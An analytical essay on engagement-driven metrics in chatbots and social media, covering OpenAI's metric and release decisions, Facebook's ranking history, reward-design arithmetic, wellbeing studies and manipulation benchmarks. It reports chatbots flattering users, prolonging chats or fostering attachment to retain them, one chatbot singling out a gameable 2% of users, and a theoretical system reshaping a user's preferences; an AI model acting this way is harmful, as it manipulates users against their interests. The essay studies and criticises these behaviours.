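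GPT-4o kept some devoted users. OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers after they complained that GPT-5 was colder, then announced that it would retire the model on 13 February 2026. By then, 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it every day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users, but the same share of 800 million weekly users would be 800,000.

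### "Code Orange" and return visits

OpenAI declared two "code oranges" in 2025, with different aims. The Journal reports that the first, in the spring, put more people to work on sycophancy. Turley declared the second in October because ChatGPT faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users. Platformer also reported the goal, and said ChatGPT's usage had been flat since the summer while Google's Gemini had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October.

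A goal like this doesn't specify how staff should reach it. If 800 million weekly users each visited on three days a week, ChatGPT would have about 343 million users on an average day. OpenAI could raise that by 5% by attracting 40 million more weekly users who visit as often, or by getting each existing user to visit on one extra day about every seven weeks. Better search results might bring people back more often, but so might a chatbot that they find hard to stop using. The reported goal is therefore good evidence that OpenAI wanted more users or more frequent use, but weak evidence that it was willing to manipulate people to get them.

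In a "code red" memo in December, Altman said that OpenAI should be at the top of rankings such as LM Arena and told staff to improve the product through "better use of user signals". This kind of data had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, but according to the Journal, Altman believed that OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects. The company said that it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence, and that it balanced the feedback with expert review and extensive testing. OpenAI had also changed its release rules after the April update.

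OpenAI defends return visits as a measure of usefulness. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), it wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It added that it watches whether they return daily, weekly or monthly because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. An OpenAI spokesperson gave the Times nearly the same answer and called the aim "healthy engagement".

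Return visits are a better measure than minutes, because a chatbot that solves a problem quickly is used for less time but may be used again. However, users came back more often to OpenAI's own HH model, and within days the company judged it worse for them. Ruth's 30 evenings of reassurance would also count as a success by this standard. A much better measure is whether people did what they came for. OpenAI's post gives no figures for this and doesn't explain how the company measures it, whereas staff could follow daily users on internal dashboards.

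### Measures in late 2026

By December 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had told staff in a memo that the company's most important metric would be "time-discounted revenue", according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026). Staff were to consider a project's effect on revenue before starting it. Brockman called weekly users a proxy that needs "a second step to turn into revenue".

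Time-discounted revenue counts expected income but gives less weight to income that arrives later. Suppose a subscriber pays \$20 a month, a share $s$ of subscribers stay from each month to the next, and the company discounts future income by 1% a month. One new subscriber is then worth

$$V = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} 20\left(\frac{s}{1.01}\right)^t = \frac{20}{1 - s/1.01}$$

This comes to about \$337 if 95% stay each month and \$404 if 96% do. One more percentage point of monthly retention adds 20% to the subscriber's value, so retention still matters a lot under the new measure, as long as retained subscribers bring in money. Brockman also told staff to plan most projects over about six months. If they counted only six months of income, the same improvement would add about 2.5%, and a quick sale would look better than keeping a customer's trust.

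The change could even reduce the pressure to make ChatGPT habit-forming. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026), a fuller Chinese account of the Bloomberg report, says Brockman expected leading reasoning models to be the main source of revenue for the next two years. OpenAI said revenue from its business customers was running at twice its earlier rate after the third quarter. Companies that pay for finished work have little reason to want longer chats. But only 100 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users subscribe, and ads still give OpenAI a reason to prolong chats with many of the rest. The reports of the memo also don't cover how OpenAI now chooses between versions of a model, the decision that went wrong with HH.

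OpenAI also still intends to increase its weekly users, a person familiar with the plans told Bloomberg. The company had missed an internal target of one billion by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). In early 2026, Altman told staff that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month, The Decoder reported. In public, OpenAI has cited record daily and weekly users as a sign of growth, and its *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) presents more frequent use as deeper use of the product.

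OpenAI gives its business customers different advice. In *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026), it tells finance chiefs that the number of active users is too weak a measure of AI's value, and that they should look at "work accomplished". The same reasoning applies to people who use ChatGPT at home, so Ruth could reasonably ask whether it had helped her find out where she stands.

Rivals' published measures also mostly count use. The comparison with Gemini is based on monthly users, Meta's companion team judges its models by the breadth and depth of engagement, and Chai cites monetisation and engagement. These measures differ in how much they reward compulsive use. In the hypothetical example, Ruth opens the app on 30 evenings a month if it keeps reassuring her and on 4 if it gives her blunter advice. She counts as one monthly user either way, but her contribution to average daily users falls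 from 1 to 0.13 with the blunter advice. A company that picks its models by monthly users therefore has less reason to prefer the version that keeps her anxious, although monthly figures take longer to collect and are less convenient for an A/B test.

### Two earlier decisions at Facebook

Facebook faced the same kind of choice years before chatbots, when it decided how to rank posts in its News Feed. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, between friends and family. He cited research that passively watching videos and reading articles was worse for wellbeing than interacting with other people, and predicted that people would spend less time on Facebook. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes internal documents showing that the company had another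 motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

To measure success, Facebook gave points to what people did with a post. A like was worth 1 point, a reaction such as an emoji 5, and a significant comment 30, with multipliers for how closely the people were connected. Leaving out the multipliers, an invented family photo and an invented post that starts a quarrel would score:

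| | Points each | Family photo | Quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 300 (300 points) | 40 (40 points) |
| Emoji reactions | 5 | 20 (100 points) | 60 (300 points) |
| Significant comments | 30 | 5 (150 points) | 50 (1,500 points) |
| Total | | 550 points | 1,840 points |

The quarrel scores more than three times as much because the points measure how much people interacted, not whether they enjoyed it. BuzzFeed's chief executive complained to Facebook in 2018 that divisive posts were doing best. One post with a provocative title about white people had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. A Polish political party estimated that the new ranking had led it to increase the negative share of its posts from 50% to 80%.

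The change did some of what Zuckerberg had promised. Tests in August 2018 showed that time on Facebook had fallen, as he predicted, and that users found posts from close connections more meaningful. They also showed that the change had slowed the decline in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users. But in repeated surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse. The wellbeing motive may well have been sincere, but at first it supported the same decisions as the business motive, so nobody had to choose between them.

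By 2020 Facebook had to choose between reducing the spread of false posts and protecting its score for meaningful social interactions (MSI). Its data scientists had found that false posts would spread less if it stopped boosting content that it expected long chains of people to reshare. Facebook removed the boost for political and health information that spring. When Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed going further, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea. But, she wrote to colleagues, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." This is a fairly exact case of repurposing, because Facebook had introduced the MSI score in the name of wellbeing and was now using it as a reason to hold back a change meant to reduce harm.

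Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president, replied that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that the company had a team to limit the damage. A spokesman, Andy Stone, said a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, many of which were older than Facebook. He is surely right, but his reply doesn't answer the narrower complaint that the ranking rewarded hostile posts. In August 2021 Facebook announced it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Backstrom said the drawbacks of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics.

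The second case is closer to chatbot training because it involved a model of people's considered judgements. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) report in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* that Facebook asked users whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated bad. A team trained a model to predict these ratings and moved the posts it scored as bad further down people's feeds. In early tests, users saw fewer objectionable posts but also opened Facebook less often.

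The team wrote in an internal summary that the results were good "except that it led to a decrease in sessions", so it ran a second experiment that demoted a larger set of posts, but less strongly. More objectionable posts stayed in people's feeds, but visits and time spent no longer fell. Facebook approved that version.

With HH, OpenAI treated safety as a minimum and chose among the versions that met it based on users' reactions. In the "bad for the world" test, the team was trying to improve the feed, but a drop in usage was enough to rule out a change. Suppose strong demotion cuts views of harmful posts by 30% and visits by 0.5%, while mild demotion cuts those views by 10% and leaves visits unchanged. A company that refuses to lose any visits must choose mild demotion, however harmful the posts are. A company willing to lose a few could debate how many visits the extra protection was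 worth.

Facebook disputed parts of this history. Joe Osborne, a spokesman, told Roose and colleagues that the company never changes the News Feed "solely" because of the effect on time spent, and that the people speaking to the Times had no authority over such decisions. Guy Rosen, who ran the division responsible for cleaning up the platform, denied that Facebook had shelved two other proposals because they reduced usage. One would have told people that they had interacted with false news, and the other would have demoted posts that attract hateful comments. Neither reply contradicts the team's written summary of the "bad for the world" test. Facebook did approve a version that demoted harmful posts, so usage wasn't its only concern, but the team said it tried a weaker version because visits fell.

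## How to tell a wellbeing use from an engagement use

The Facebook case is unusually easy to judge because the team wrote down why it weakened its own change. Most companies leave no such record, so someone with inside access, such as an auditor or a worried engineer, has to infer a system's purpose from what it rewards and what actions its scores trigger. Asking staff about their intentions is less useful, because a team can sincerely want to help people and still train on a signal that rewards retention.

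### Six questions for someone with inside access

| Question | Answer that suggests wellbeing | Answer that suggests engagement |
|---|---|---|
| What do the labels record? | Whether users got what they came for | Whether they replied, stayed or returned |
| Over what period? | Weeks, with follow-up | Until the next message or the next day |
| How much weight does engagement carry? | Removing it rarely changes which reply wins | Removing it often changes the winner |
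| What action does a high score trigger? | Help, a referral or a break | An offer, a notification or another question |
| Which result stops a release? | A fall in welfare | A fall in usage |
| Does reward rise when a satisfied user leaves? | It rises, or at least holds steady | It falls |

The answers will be mixed for most real systems. The release question is the most revealing, because a company that stops a release gives something up. An auditor can ask for the last ten versions the company held back and the reason for each. If the company held back four for weak usage and none for poor welfare, either every version was good for people or the welfare measure doesn't affect release decisions. The welfare scores of the released versions would help show which.

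A wellbeing label has to measure something about the user's life and be collected late enough to reflect it. A long measurement period is not enough on its own, since day-30 retention takes a month to collect and still shows only that someone came back.

The auditor can test whether the system rewards the chatbot for letting satisfied users leave. She collects conversations whose users later confirmed that they had got what they came for, and scores each one as it originally ended, using the company's reward model. Then she adds an unnecessary exchange, in which the chatbot raises a new topic and the user answers, and scores the longer version. If the score usually goes up, the system rewards the chatbot for prolonging conversations after users have what they need. A reward that adds up a score for every reply will almost always fail this test, since five replies at 0.6 each total 3.0 and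 eight total 4.8. Chai's continuation label also fails, because it gives a lower score to whichever reply the user leaves after.

She should also try the test on users who haven't had any help yet. A reward can make an assistant end conversations too early, as Meta found when its assistant said goodbye to people who had just started chatting.

### Two replies and three rules

Suppose it's nearly midnight and Ruth has a job interview in the morning. Reply A gives her the two questions she is most likely to face and suggests she get some sleep. Reply B offers to rehearse the whole interview with her now. One model, trained on follow-up surveys, scores the replies for welfare, $h$, and another scores them for continued use, $u$. Reply A gets $h=0.8$ and $u=0.3$, and reply B gets $h=0.5$ and $u=0.9$.

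If the company combines the scores as $(1-w)h + wu$, reply B wins when

$$0.5(1-w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1-w) + 0.3w, \qquad \text{that is, when} \quad w > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

At $w = 0.35$, the company could truthfully say that it gives welfare nearly twice as much weight as engagement, but Ruth would still get the midnight rehearsal.

The weight also means little without the scale of the scores. If the company doubled both use scores, to 0.6 and 1.8, reply B would win once $w$ passed 0.2. In general the tipping point is

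$$w^* = \frac{\Delta h}{\Delta h + \Delta u}$$

where $\Delta h$ is A's lead in welfare and $\Delta u$ is B's lead in use. An auditor who hears that engagement has "only a 20% weight" should therefore ask for something else: the share of real pairs in which the winner changes when the engagement term is removed.

With a welfare floor, the company instead discards every reply that scores below the floor and picks the most engaging of the rest. Adding a reply C, with $h=0.62$ and $u=0.95$, shows how this can go wrong. Reply C coaches Ruth through one hard question and then offers another.

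| Rule | Winner from A and B | Winner with C added |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, $w = 0.2$ | A | A (0.70 against 0.69) |
| Weighted sum, $w = 0.35$ | B | C |
| Floor of 0.6, then most use | A | C |
| Floor of 0.5, then most use | B | C |
| Most welfare, with use only monitored | A | A |

The floor of 0.6 rules out reply B, but the replies above it are ranked only by engagement, so C beats a reply that is clearly better for Ruth. OpenAI used the same structure, with safety tests as the floor, when it chose the GPT-4o version that it soon withdrew. Floors suit hard limits, such as never encouraging self-harm, but they're a poor way to choose among acceptable replies, which is most of what a chatbot does.

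Only the monitoring rule results in choosing A regardless of the other numbers. It also lets the team use usage data to detect faults. A welfare score is only a model's estimate and may miss a fault that users notice at once, such as replies that have become slow or dull, so a sudden fall in use is a good reason to look for one. But if the team responds to every fall by retraining until use recovers, use has become an objective again. The company should decide in advance who investigates a fall and what evidence about welfare would justify a change.

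### Why a well-meaning company can misread long sessions

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how engagement can mislead a company that only wants to make its users happy. Their example is a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping someone will take the bowl away.

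In their model a user works through a stream of items, such as posts or videos, and has two selves. The reflective self gets an average value $\bar v$ from each item and gives up $W$, the value of whatever else it could be doing. After each item it still wants more with probability $q$. The impulsive self grabs the next item with probability $p$, whether or not the reflective self has had enough. Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ the content's "moreishness". The expected length of a session, $T$, and the expected benefit to the reflective self, $S$, are then

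$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad E[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The first term in each formula covers the time the user wanted to spend, and the second covers the time after that. If the benefit would be negative, the reflective self stays away altogether. With invented values of $\bar v = 3$ and $W = 1$:

| | $q$ | $p$ | Items per session | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
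| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Holds the user's interest longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 6 |
| As moreish as the user will tolerate | 0.80 | 0.91 | 15 | 0 |

The company's logs contain only the session length. Sessions rise from five items to nine in both the second and third rows, so an A/B test would score the two changes equally, although one nearly doubles the benefit and the other cuts it by 40%. If the company can adjust only moreishness and keeps increasing it, sessions are longest when the user gets no benefit from the product. If the company increases it any further, she quits abruptly. Kleinberg and colleagues prove this result and link it to users who spend hours on a site every day and then delete their accounts.

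Even when content isn't moreish, engagement can be a misleading measure of benefit if the content takes longer to deliver less, as when a series of instructional videos covers what one short video could, or a chatbot spreads an answer over six messages. But if nothing on offer is very moreish and everything is about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit. Whether it's safe to optimise for engagement therefore depends on the product and can't be determined from usage data alone.

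A survey can tell the second and third rows apart by asking people how long they had meant to stay. Users consumed nine items in both rows, but they wanted nine in the second and only five in the third. A company can also check whether people feel better or worse about their longer sessions. Neither answer makes a good training target, because a product would also cause no regret if nobody used it.

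The model counts only the reflective self's wishes, which is a moral choice as well as a simplification. It also assumes that people can predict fairly accurately what a visit will do for them and that using the product doesn't change them.

### When the product changes what people want

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that people stay the same. It represents the user's preferences, beliefs and emotions as a state of mind, $\theta$, which the system's actions can alter. The reward, $R_\theta$, depends on that state, so the same action can earn a different reward after the user changes.

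In their example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one costs the system 100 points but turns him into someone who likes them, and each further one earns 100. Suppose the system maximises the sum of Bob's reactions as he has them:

$$\sum_{t} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$ and $a_t$ is what the system does. If the system has more than two steps, its best plan is to convert Bob. Over ten steps it would collect 800 points, and Bob would end up content with an outcome he would have rejected at the start. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks optimize for roughly this sum, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. The same is true of replies and return visits to a chatbot.

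Judging everything by the user's original wishes doesn't solve the problem. A therapy chatbot that learned what Charlie approves of today might keep encouraging unhealthy thoughts that he would otherwise have come to question. Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what the system should aim for. Each either permits influence that people wouldn't want or is so cautious that, by its standard, the best action in many settings is to do nothing.

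This weakens any claim to have measured welfare objectively, including the $h$ in Ruth's example. If she says in March that she wants to rely on the chatbot less, and in June that she's happy relying on it, her happiness in June is poor evidence that the chatbot was good for her. An auditor should collect judgements from before and after, and have people examine the cases where the judgements conflict.

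The theory also complicates the advice to use longer periods. Under fairly weak conditions, a system that maximises users' moment-by-moment reactions over a long enough period will have an incentive to influence them, and shortening the period can create other incentives to influence them. Late outcomes are therefore safer as a check on a finished chatbot than as a reward for training one. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage, without a theory, to help friends whose wishes change.

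### Do people return to what helps them?

A return visit suggests that a user expects at least to break even, but it doesn't show which of two versions of a product helps more. A company could object that it is condescending to trust a researcher's score over adults' own decisions to come back, since adults know what is good for them. The model of the two selves partly supports this objection, because the reflective self decides whether to open the app in the first place. But users in the last row of the table also come back, even though the product does nothing for them on balance.

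People can also be wrong about what they would miss. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers induced people to stop using social media. Presumably many of them had been returning every day, yet those who stopped appeared no less happy, and some appeared happier. This is the right kind of experiment because the researchers changed how much people used the product. The best-known chatbot studies mostly compare people who chose their own level of use.

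*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025), a joint project of OpenAI and MIT, reports 4,076 survey responses from people who used ChatGPT's voice mode. Of these, 1,743 came from "power users", who had ranked among the 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day, and 2,333 from a random sample of the rest. The two groups answered similarly, though power users were slightly more likely to regard ChatGPT as a friend and to be upset when it changed. The survey questions were mainly about how people saw ChatGPT, so the results reveal little about whether heavy users were better or worse off. They also cover only people who chose to answer a pop-up.

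In the accompanying trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end than people who spent less, even after the researchers adjusted for differences at the start.

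That result is weaker than the term "randomised trial" suggests, because the researchers randomised the voice and the topic but let participants choose how long they talked. Someone whose month was going badly may have talked more. On average, people became slightly less lonely and socialised less. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes, since there was no group without a chatbot for comparison.

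The results for the features the study did randomise don't support a simple link between time spent and harm. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day and users of the engaging voice 6.16, or 42% more. Yet for a given amount of use, the engaging voice went with less loneliness and less dependence than text. Because the voice itself affected how long people stayed, comparing the groups without adjusting for time would be cleaner. Personal conversations went with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones, so two measures of harm can move in opposite directions.

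Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and that the company did not act for months on a suggestion to remind people in very long sessions to take a break. The critics were right that the study lacked causal evidence. But a reminder is easy to add, and showing it to a random half of heavy users would have provided that evidence.

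The largest of these surveys to focus on a companion app found that the purpose of use matters more than the amount. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, and *Nature Human Behaviour* later published the study as *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026). More intense use was associated with higher wellbeing, but people who mainly wanted companionship had lower wellbeing than those who used the app for other reasons (coefficient −0.48, 95% confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25).

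Among people who used chatbots mainly for something other than companionship, an extra standard deviation of intensity went with 0.30 more wellbeing. Among those who came mainly for companionship, the estimate was almost exactly zero (0.30 − 0.31). Heavier use therefore went with a wider gap between the groups, because only the first group reported doing better. In the companionship group, an extra standard deviation of self-disclosure went with about 0.30 less wellbeing. Both associations differed significantly between the groups only when the researchers classified people by their stated main purpose, which was companionship for just 11.8%. The researchers also tried a broader measure, which counted the 51% who described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "partner". With that measure, neither difference was significant.

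The positive link between intensity and wellbeing is weak support for a company that tracks minutes. Only two of the seven questions behind the intensity score are about how many chatbots people use and for how long. The others are about emotional connection and daily routine, and someone who feels good about a habit will probably report feeling good in general. Among the 237 people who shared their chat histories, intensity had no significant link with wellbeing.

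The headline of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) is more causal than a one-off survey can justify, and Zhang and colleagues state that they can't establish cause. Stanford HAI also reports that intense use went with poor wellbeing among people with few close ties, but the regression shows the opposite. More intense use went with about 0.36 more wellbeing for someone whose network was one standard deviation smaller than average, compared with 0.14 for someone whose network was one standard deviation larger. Lonely people may benefit from these apps, or the happier ones among them may use the apps more.

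Following the same people over time can help show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. Lonely people were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, and doing so may have made them lonelier. If both are true, a survey taken at one moment will overstate the harm, because it includes loneliness that people already had. In the month-long British trial, Kirk and colleagues randomised how friendly the chatbot was and found no average effect on emotional health.

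Wellbeing uses are hard to tell from engagement uses partly because a chatbot can increase one benefit while reducing another. PsyPost's *The hidden cost of artificial empathy* reports experiments in which people imagined talking to an emotionally intelligent chatbot. A more immersive version seemed to offer greater psychological benefits but further reduced their wish to spend time with other people. Imagined conversations are weak evidence, but a company that measured only mood would have missed the effect on users' wish for human company.

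These results undermine the claim that usage can stand in for welfare, because the relationship between the two depends on why people came, what they talk about and which outcome researchers measure. A company that wants to treat return visits as a sign of welfare should first randomise something that changes how often people return, such as reminders or daily limits, and then measure how those people fare.

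### What outsiders can learn from behavioural tests

Researchers without access to a company's records can still send a chatbot prompts and examine its replies. For *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote 660 prompts, with help from language models, to provoke six kinds of manipulation. They sent the prompts to 14 models and had three language models judge the replies. On average, 77% of replies to the "user retention" prompts showed that behaviour, with rates ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B.

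The category's name is misleading, because Kran and colleagues define it as trying to foster a sense of friendship, especially in ways that misrepresent what the chatbot is. A model that agrees to be the user's best friend would count, but one that prolongs a conversation with needless questions might not. The audit of goodbyes on companion apps tested for retention much more directly. Kran and colleagues' prompts are also deliberately provocative. If 1% of real conversations resembled them, a 77% rate would mean that fewer than one conversation in a hundred showed the behaviour.

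Kran and colleagues suggest that a company's values may explain how its models score. That is plausible for overall scores, but in this category Anthropic's four models ranged from 41% to 84%. In their abstract, they make the stronger claim that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products, but the models' replies alone can't establish that. All 14 models they tested are now well out of date.

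*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) looked at companionship more closely, with 368 prompts covering 31 behaviours. In every model tested, including Gemma-3 and Claude-4, replies that encouraged a companion relationship were much more common than replies that kept a boundary. The original test used one language model as its judge. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) applied the same measures, including one for retention, with a panel of three. All three judges gave different ratings from one another only 1.57% of the time, compared with 22% for random ratings. That is reassuring, although the figure leaves out cases where two judges agreed and one didn't.

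Both tests judge single replies, but attachment tends to build up over a conversation. *CoMPASS* (2026) tests for this with a simulated user who grows a little more attached at every turn. Each step the chatbot accepts becomes the starting point for the next. The researchers ran eight leading models through 800 conversations of up to 12 turns, with control conversations for comparison. They also warn about relying on language models as judges.

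*CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 chatbots in Chinese and English over 20 turns. Its simulated user, trained on real conversations, opens up only if the chatbot earns it. In one example, a woman is terrified of her coming marriage. The warmest reply calls her "sweetheart" and tells her the fear is normal, and she closes up. She continues when a plainer reply recognises her fear of losing control of her life. The most common failure across the 28 chatbots was this kind of warmth in place of real support, and role-play models ranked near the bottom.

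That is the best current evidence that a chatbot can sound caring without being helpful, and a company could use the test to catch a chatbot drifting towards empty reassurance. But *CompanionBench* treats deeper disclosure, when the chatbot has earned it, as a sign of success. An engagement team would also want people to confide more, and Zhang and colleagues found lower wellbeing among companionship users who did, so a high score is compatible with either purpose.

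Human raters also have trouble separating the two. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 877 people read conversations and rate the chatbot. The paper's eight-item scale distinguishes flattering chatbots from challenging ones, but sycophancy was consistently linked with perceived empathy.

More basically, none of these tests follows real users. *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulation over several turns, has a language model play the user so that nobody gets hurt. That is the right ethical choice, but it means the test can't measure whether a chatbot improves or damages someone's life. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes another test, ImpactBench, as extending evaluation from what models write to what happens to people, but ImpactBench also relies on simulation. Such tests can also miss behaviour that a chatbot shows only to certain users, as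 Williams and colleagues found when 2% of their users were gameable.

Outsiders can learn more about a company's choices by comparing versions of its chatbot. Kran and colleagues couldn't systematically test the private instructions that companies give their models inside a product. But a researcher could run the same conversations through the model's programming interface and through the company's app. If the app encouraged users to keep talking and the model used directly didn't, the likely cause would be something the company had added. Repeating the test before and after each update would show when the behavior changed, so an auditor with inside access would know which release decision to ask about.

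## Safeguards inside companies and in the models

Auditors can discover that a release favoured engagement only after people have used it. Companies can act earlier by limiting which signals count towards the reward, reviewing models before release, publishing rules for them and restricting who sees sensitive data. Most of these measures help against unintended drift, but few would stop a company that had decided to change its objective, because the company usually controls the safeguards too.

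### Limits on the reward

A company can cap the weight that training gives to user signals. With the weighted sum $(1-w)h + wu$, and with welfare $h$ and use $u$ both scored between 0 and 1, the winning reply may be worse for the user than the best one available, but only up to a point. Even if the winner scores 1 for use and the best reply scores 0, the winner's welfare score can be lower by at most

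$$\Delta h_{\max} = \frac{w}{1-w}$$

The possible loss is 0.11 when $w = 0.1$ and 0.54 when $w = 0.35$, so a low cap on $w$ guarantees that the loss stays small. This guarantee holds only if the use score has fixed limits and the cap covers all user signals together. If thumbs-up, hearts, replies and return visits each get 10%, then $w$ is 0.4 and the possible loss is 0.67. Several changes to GPT-4o that each looked harmless had a similar combined effect. OpenAI says its reward signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them, but it doesn't give the weights.

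A welfare floor works differently, since no amount of use can make up for falling below it and extra welfare above it counts for nothing. In training, developers can apply the floor to the chatbot's average by giving welfare a multiplier, $\lambda$, that adjusts itself:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[u] + \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[h]-\tau), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta(\tau - \bar h)\big)$$

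Here $\tau$ is the floor, $\bar h$ is the latest average welfare score and $\eta$ sets how fast the multiplier $\lambda$ changes. While the average is below the floor, $\lambda$ grows and training gives welfare more weight. Once the average is above the floor, $\lambda$ shrinks, and if it reaches zero, training rewards only use. Where use and welfare conflict, the score of a chatbot that starts well above the floor will therefore tend to fall towards it.

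An average welfare score can also hide serious harm to a few people. If 98% of users get replies that score 0.82 and 2% get replies that score 0.10, the average is 0.806, which passes a floor of 0.80. This is a realistic worry because Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to treat a gameable 2% of users differently from everyone else. A floor on each reply would protect those users better, provided the welfare score reflected the harm.

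Han and colleagues' proposal to reward hearts only when helpfulness is high is a floor of this kind, but the bonus also needs a low cap. Suppose a reply with a welfare score $h$ of at least 0.6 earns a bonus of $0.3u$, where $u$ is its score for use. A reply with $h = 0.61$ and $u = 0.9$ then totals 0.88 and beats one with $h = 0.85$ and $u = 0$. If the bonus is $0.1u$ instead, the first reply totals only 0.70 and ranks below the second. A floor with a small capped bonus is therefore safer than either safeguard alone.

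Filtering labels is the weakest of these measures because someone has to anticipate what will go wrong. Meta's attempt to remove misleading examples about refusals barely helped, and when Williams and colleagues used a judge as a filter, their chatbot could still learn whatever the judge missed.

All these limits are settings or scripts in the training code, so the team that trains the model can change them in an afternoon, and nobody outside would know. A company can make that harder by logging every change to the reward and requiring approval from a second team that has no usage target. The published evidence comes mostly from experiments, so it is unclear how well a cap would hold up under a year of pressure to raise retention.

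### Reviews that can block a release

After withdrawing its sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised in May 2025 to explicitly approve each model's behaviour before launch. Problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality would become possible reasons to stop a release. The company committed to blocking launches based on proxy measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and publish the known limitations of even small updates.

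A basic sycophancy test takes far less work than an A/B test on 100,000 users per version. In the invented release example, testers who read about 200 replies from each of versions C and D would find a statistically significant difference in flattery roughly nine times in ten.

The choice of baseline matters more than the cost of testing. If a company blocks a new version only when its share of flattering replies is at least three percentage points higher than the last release's, five releases in a row could each add two points and pass. The fifth would then be ten points above the original. A fixed limit on the share prevents this slow rise, though someone still has to decide how much flattery is too much.

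OpenAI has since built some of the tests it lacked. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced benchmarks for emotional reliance and mental health. The company reported that an October 2025 update, prepared with more than 170 mental health experts, produced 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of its standards. This is good evidence that OpenAI now measures such problems, but not that a bad result would stop a launch.

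OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in June 2025 the company rolled back a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after release, because automated monitoring had found an increase in flagged content. The rollback responded to a safety signal after launch, but OpenAI's promise was to catch problems with behaviour before launch.

Two later fixes are more relevant. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…". Such phrasing resembles the curiosity hook that kept people chatting longest in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces the company's notices, OpenAI made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering in October 2026 for people on the free and Go plans or not signed in. The main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro subscribers stayed the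 same.

In both cases, a behaviour that might prolong conversations had reached the public. Reviewers may have missed it or judged it too mild to hold back a release, and it is unclear from the notices which happened. But the fixes are also evidence in OpenAI's favour. The October update made replies shorter and less flattering on the plans that carry ads, where a company trying to maximise viewing time would have been least willing to make that change.

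This record is bound to make the review process look worse than it is, because release notes cover only models that OpenAI released. If reviewers stopped five flattering versions in 2026, the notes would not mention them. OpenAI could answer the question by publishing how many versions it had held back and why, without revealing anything about how it trains them.

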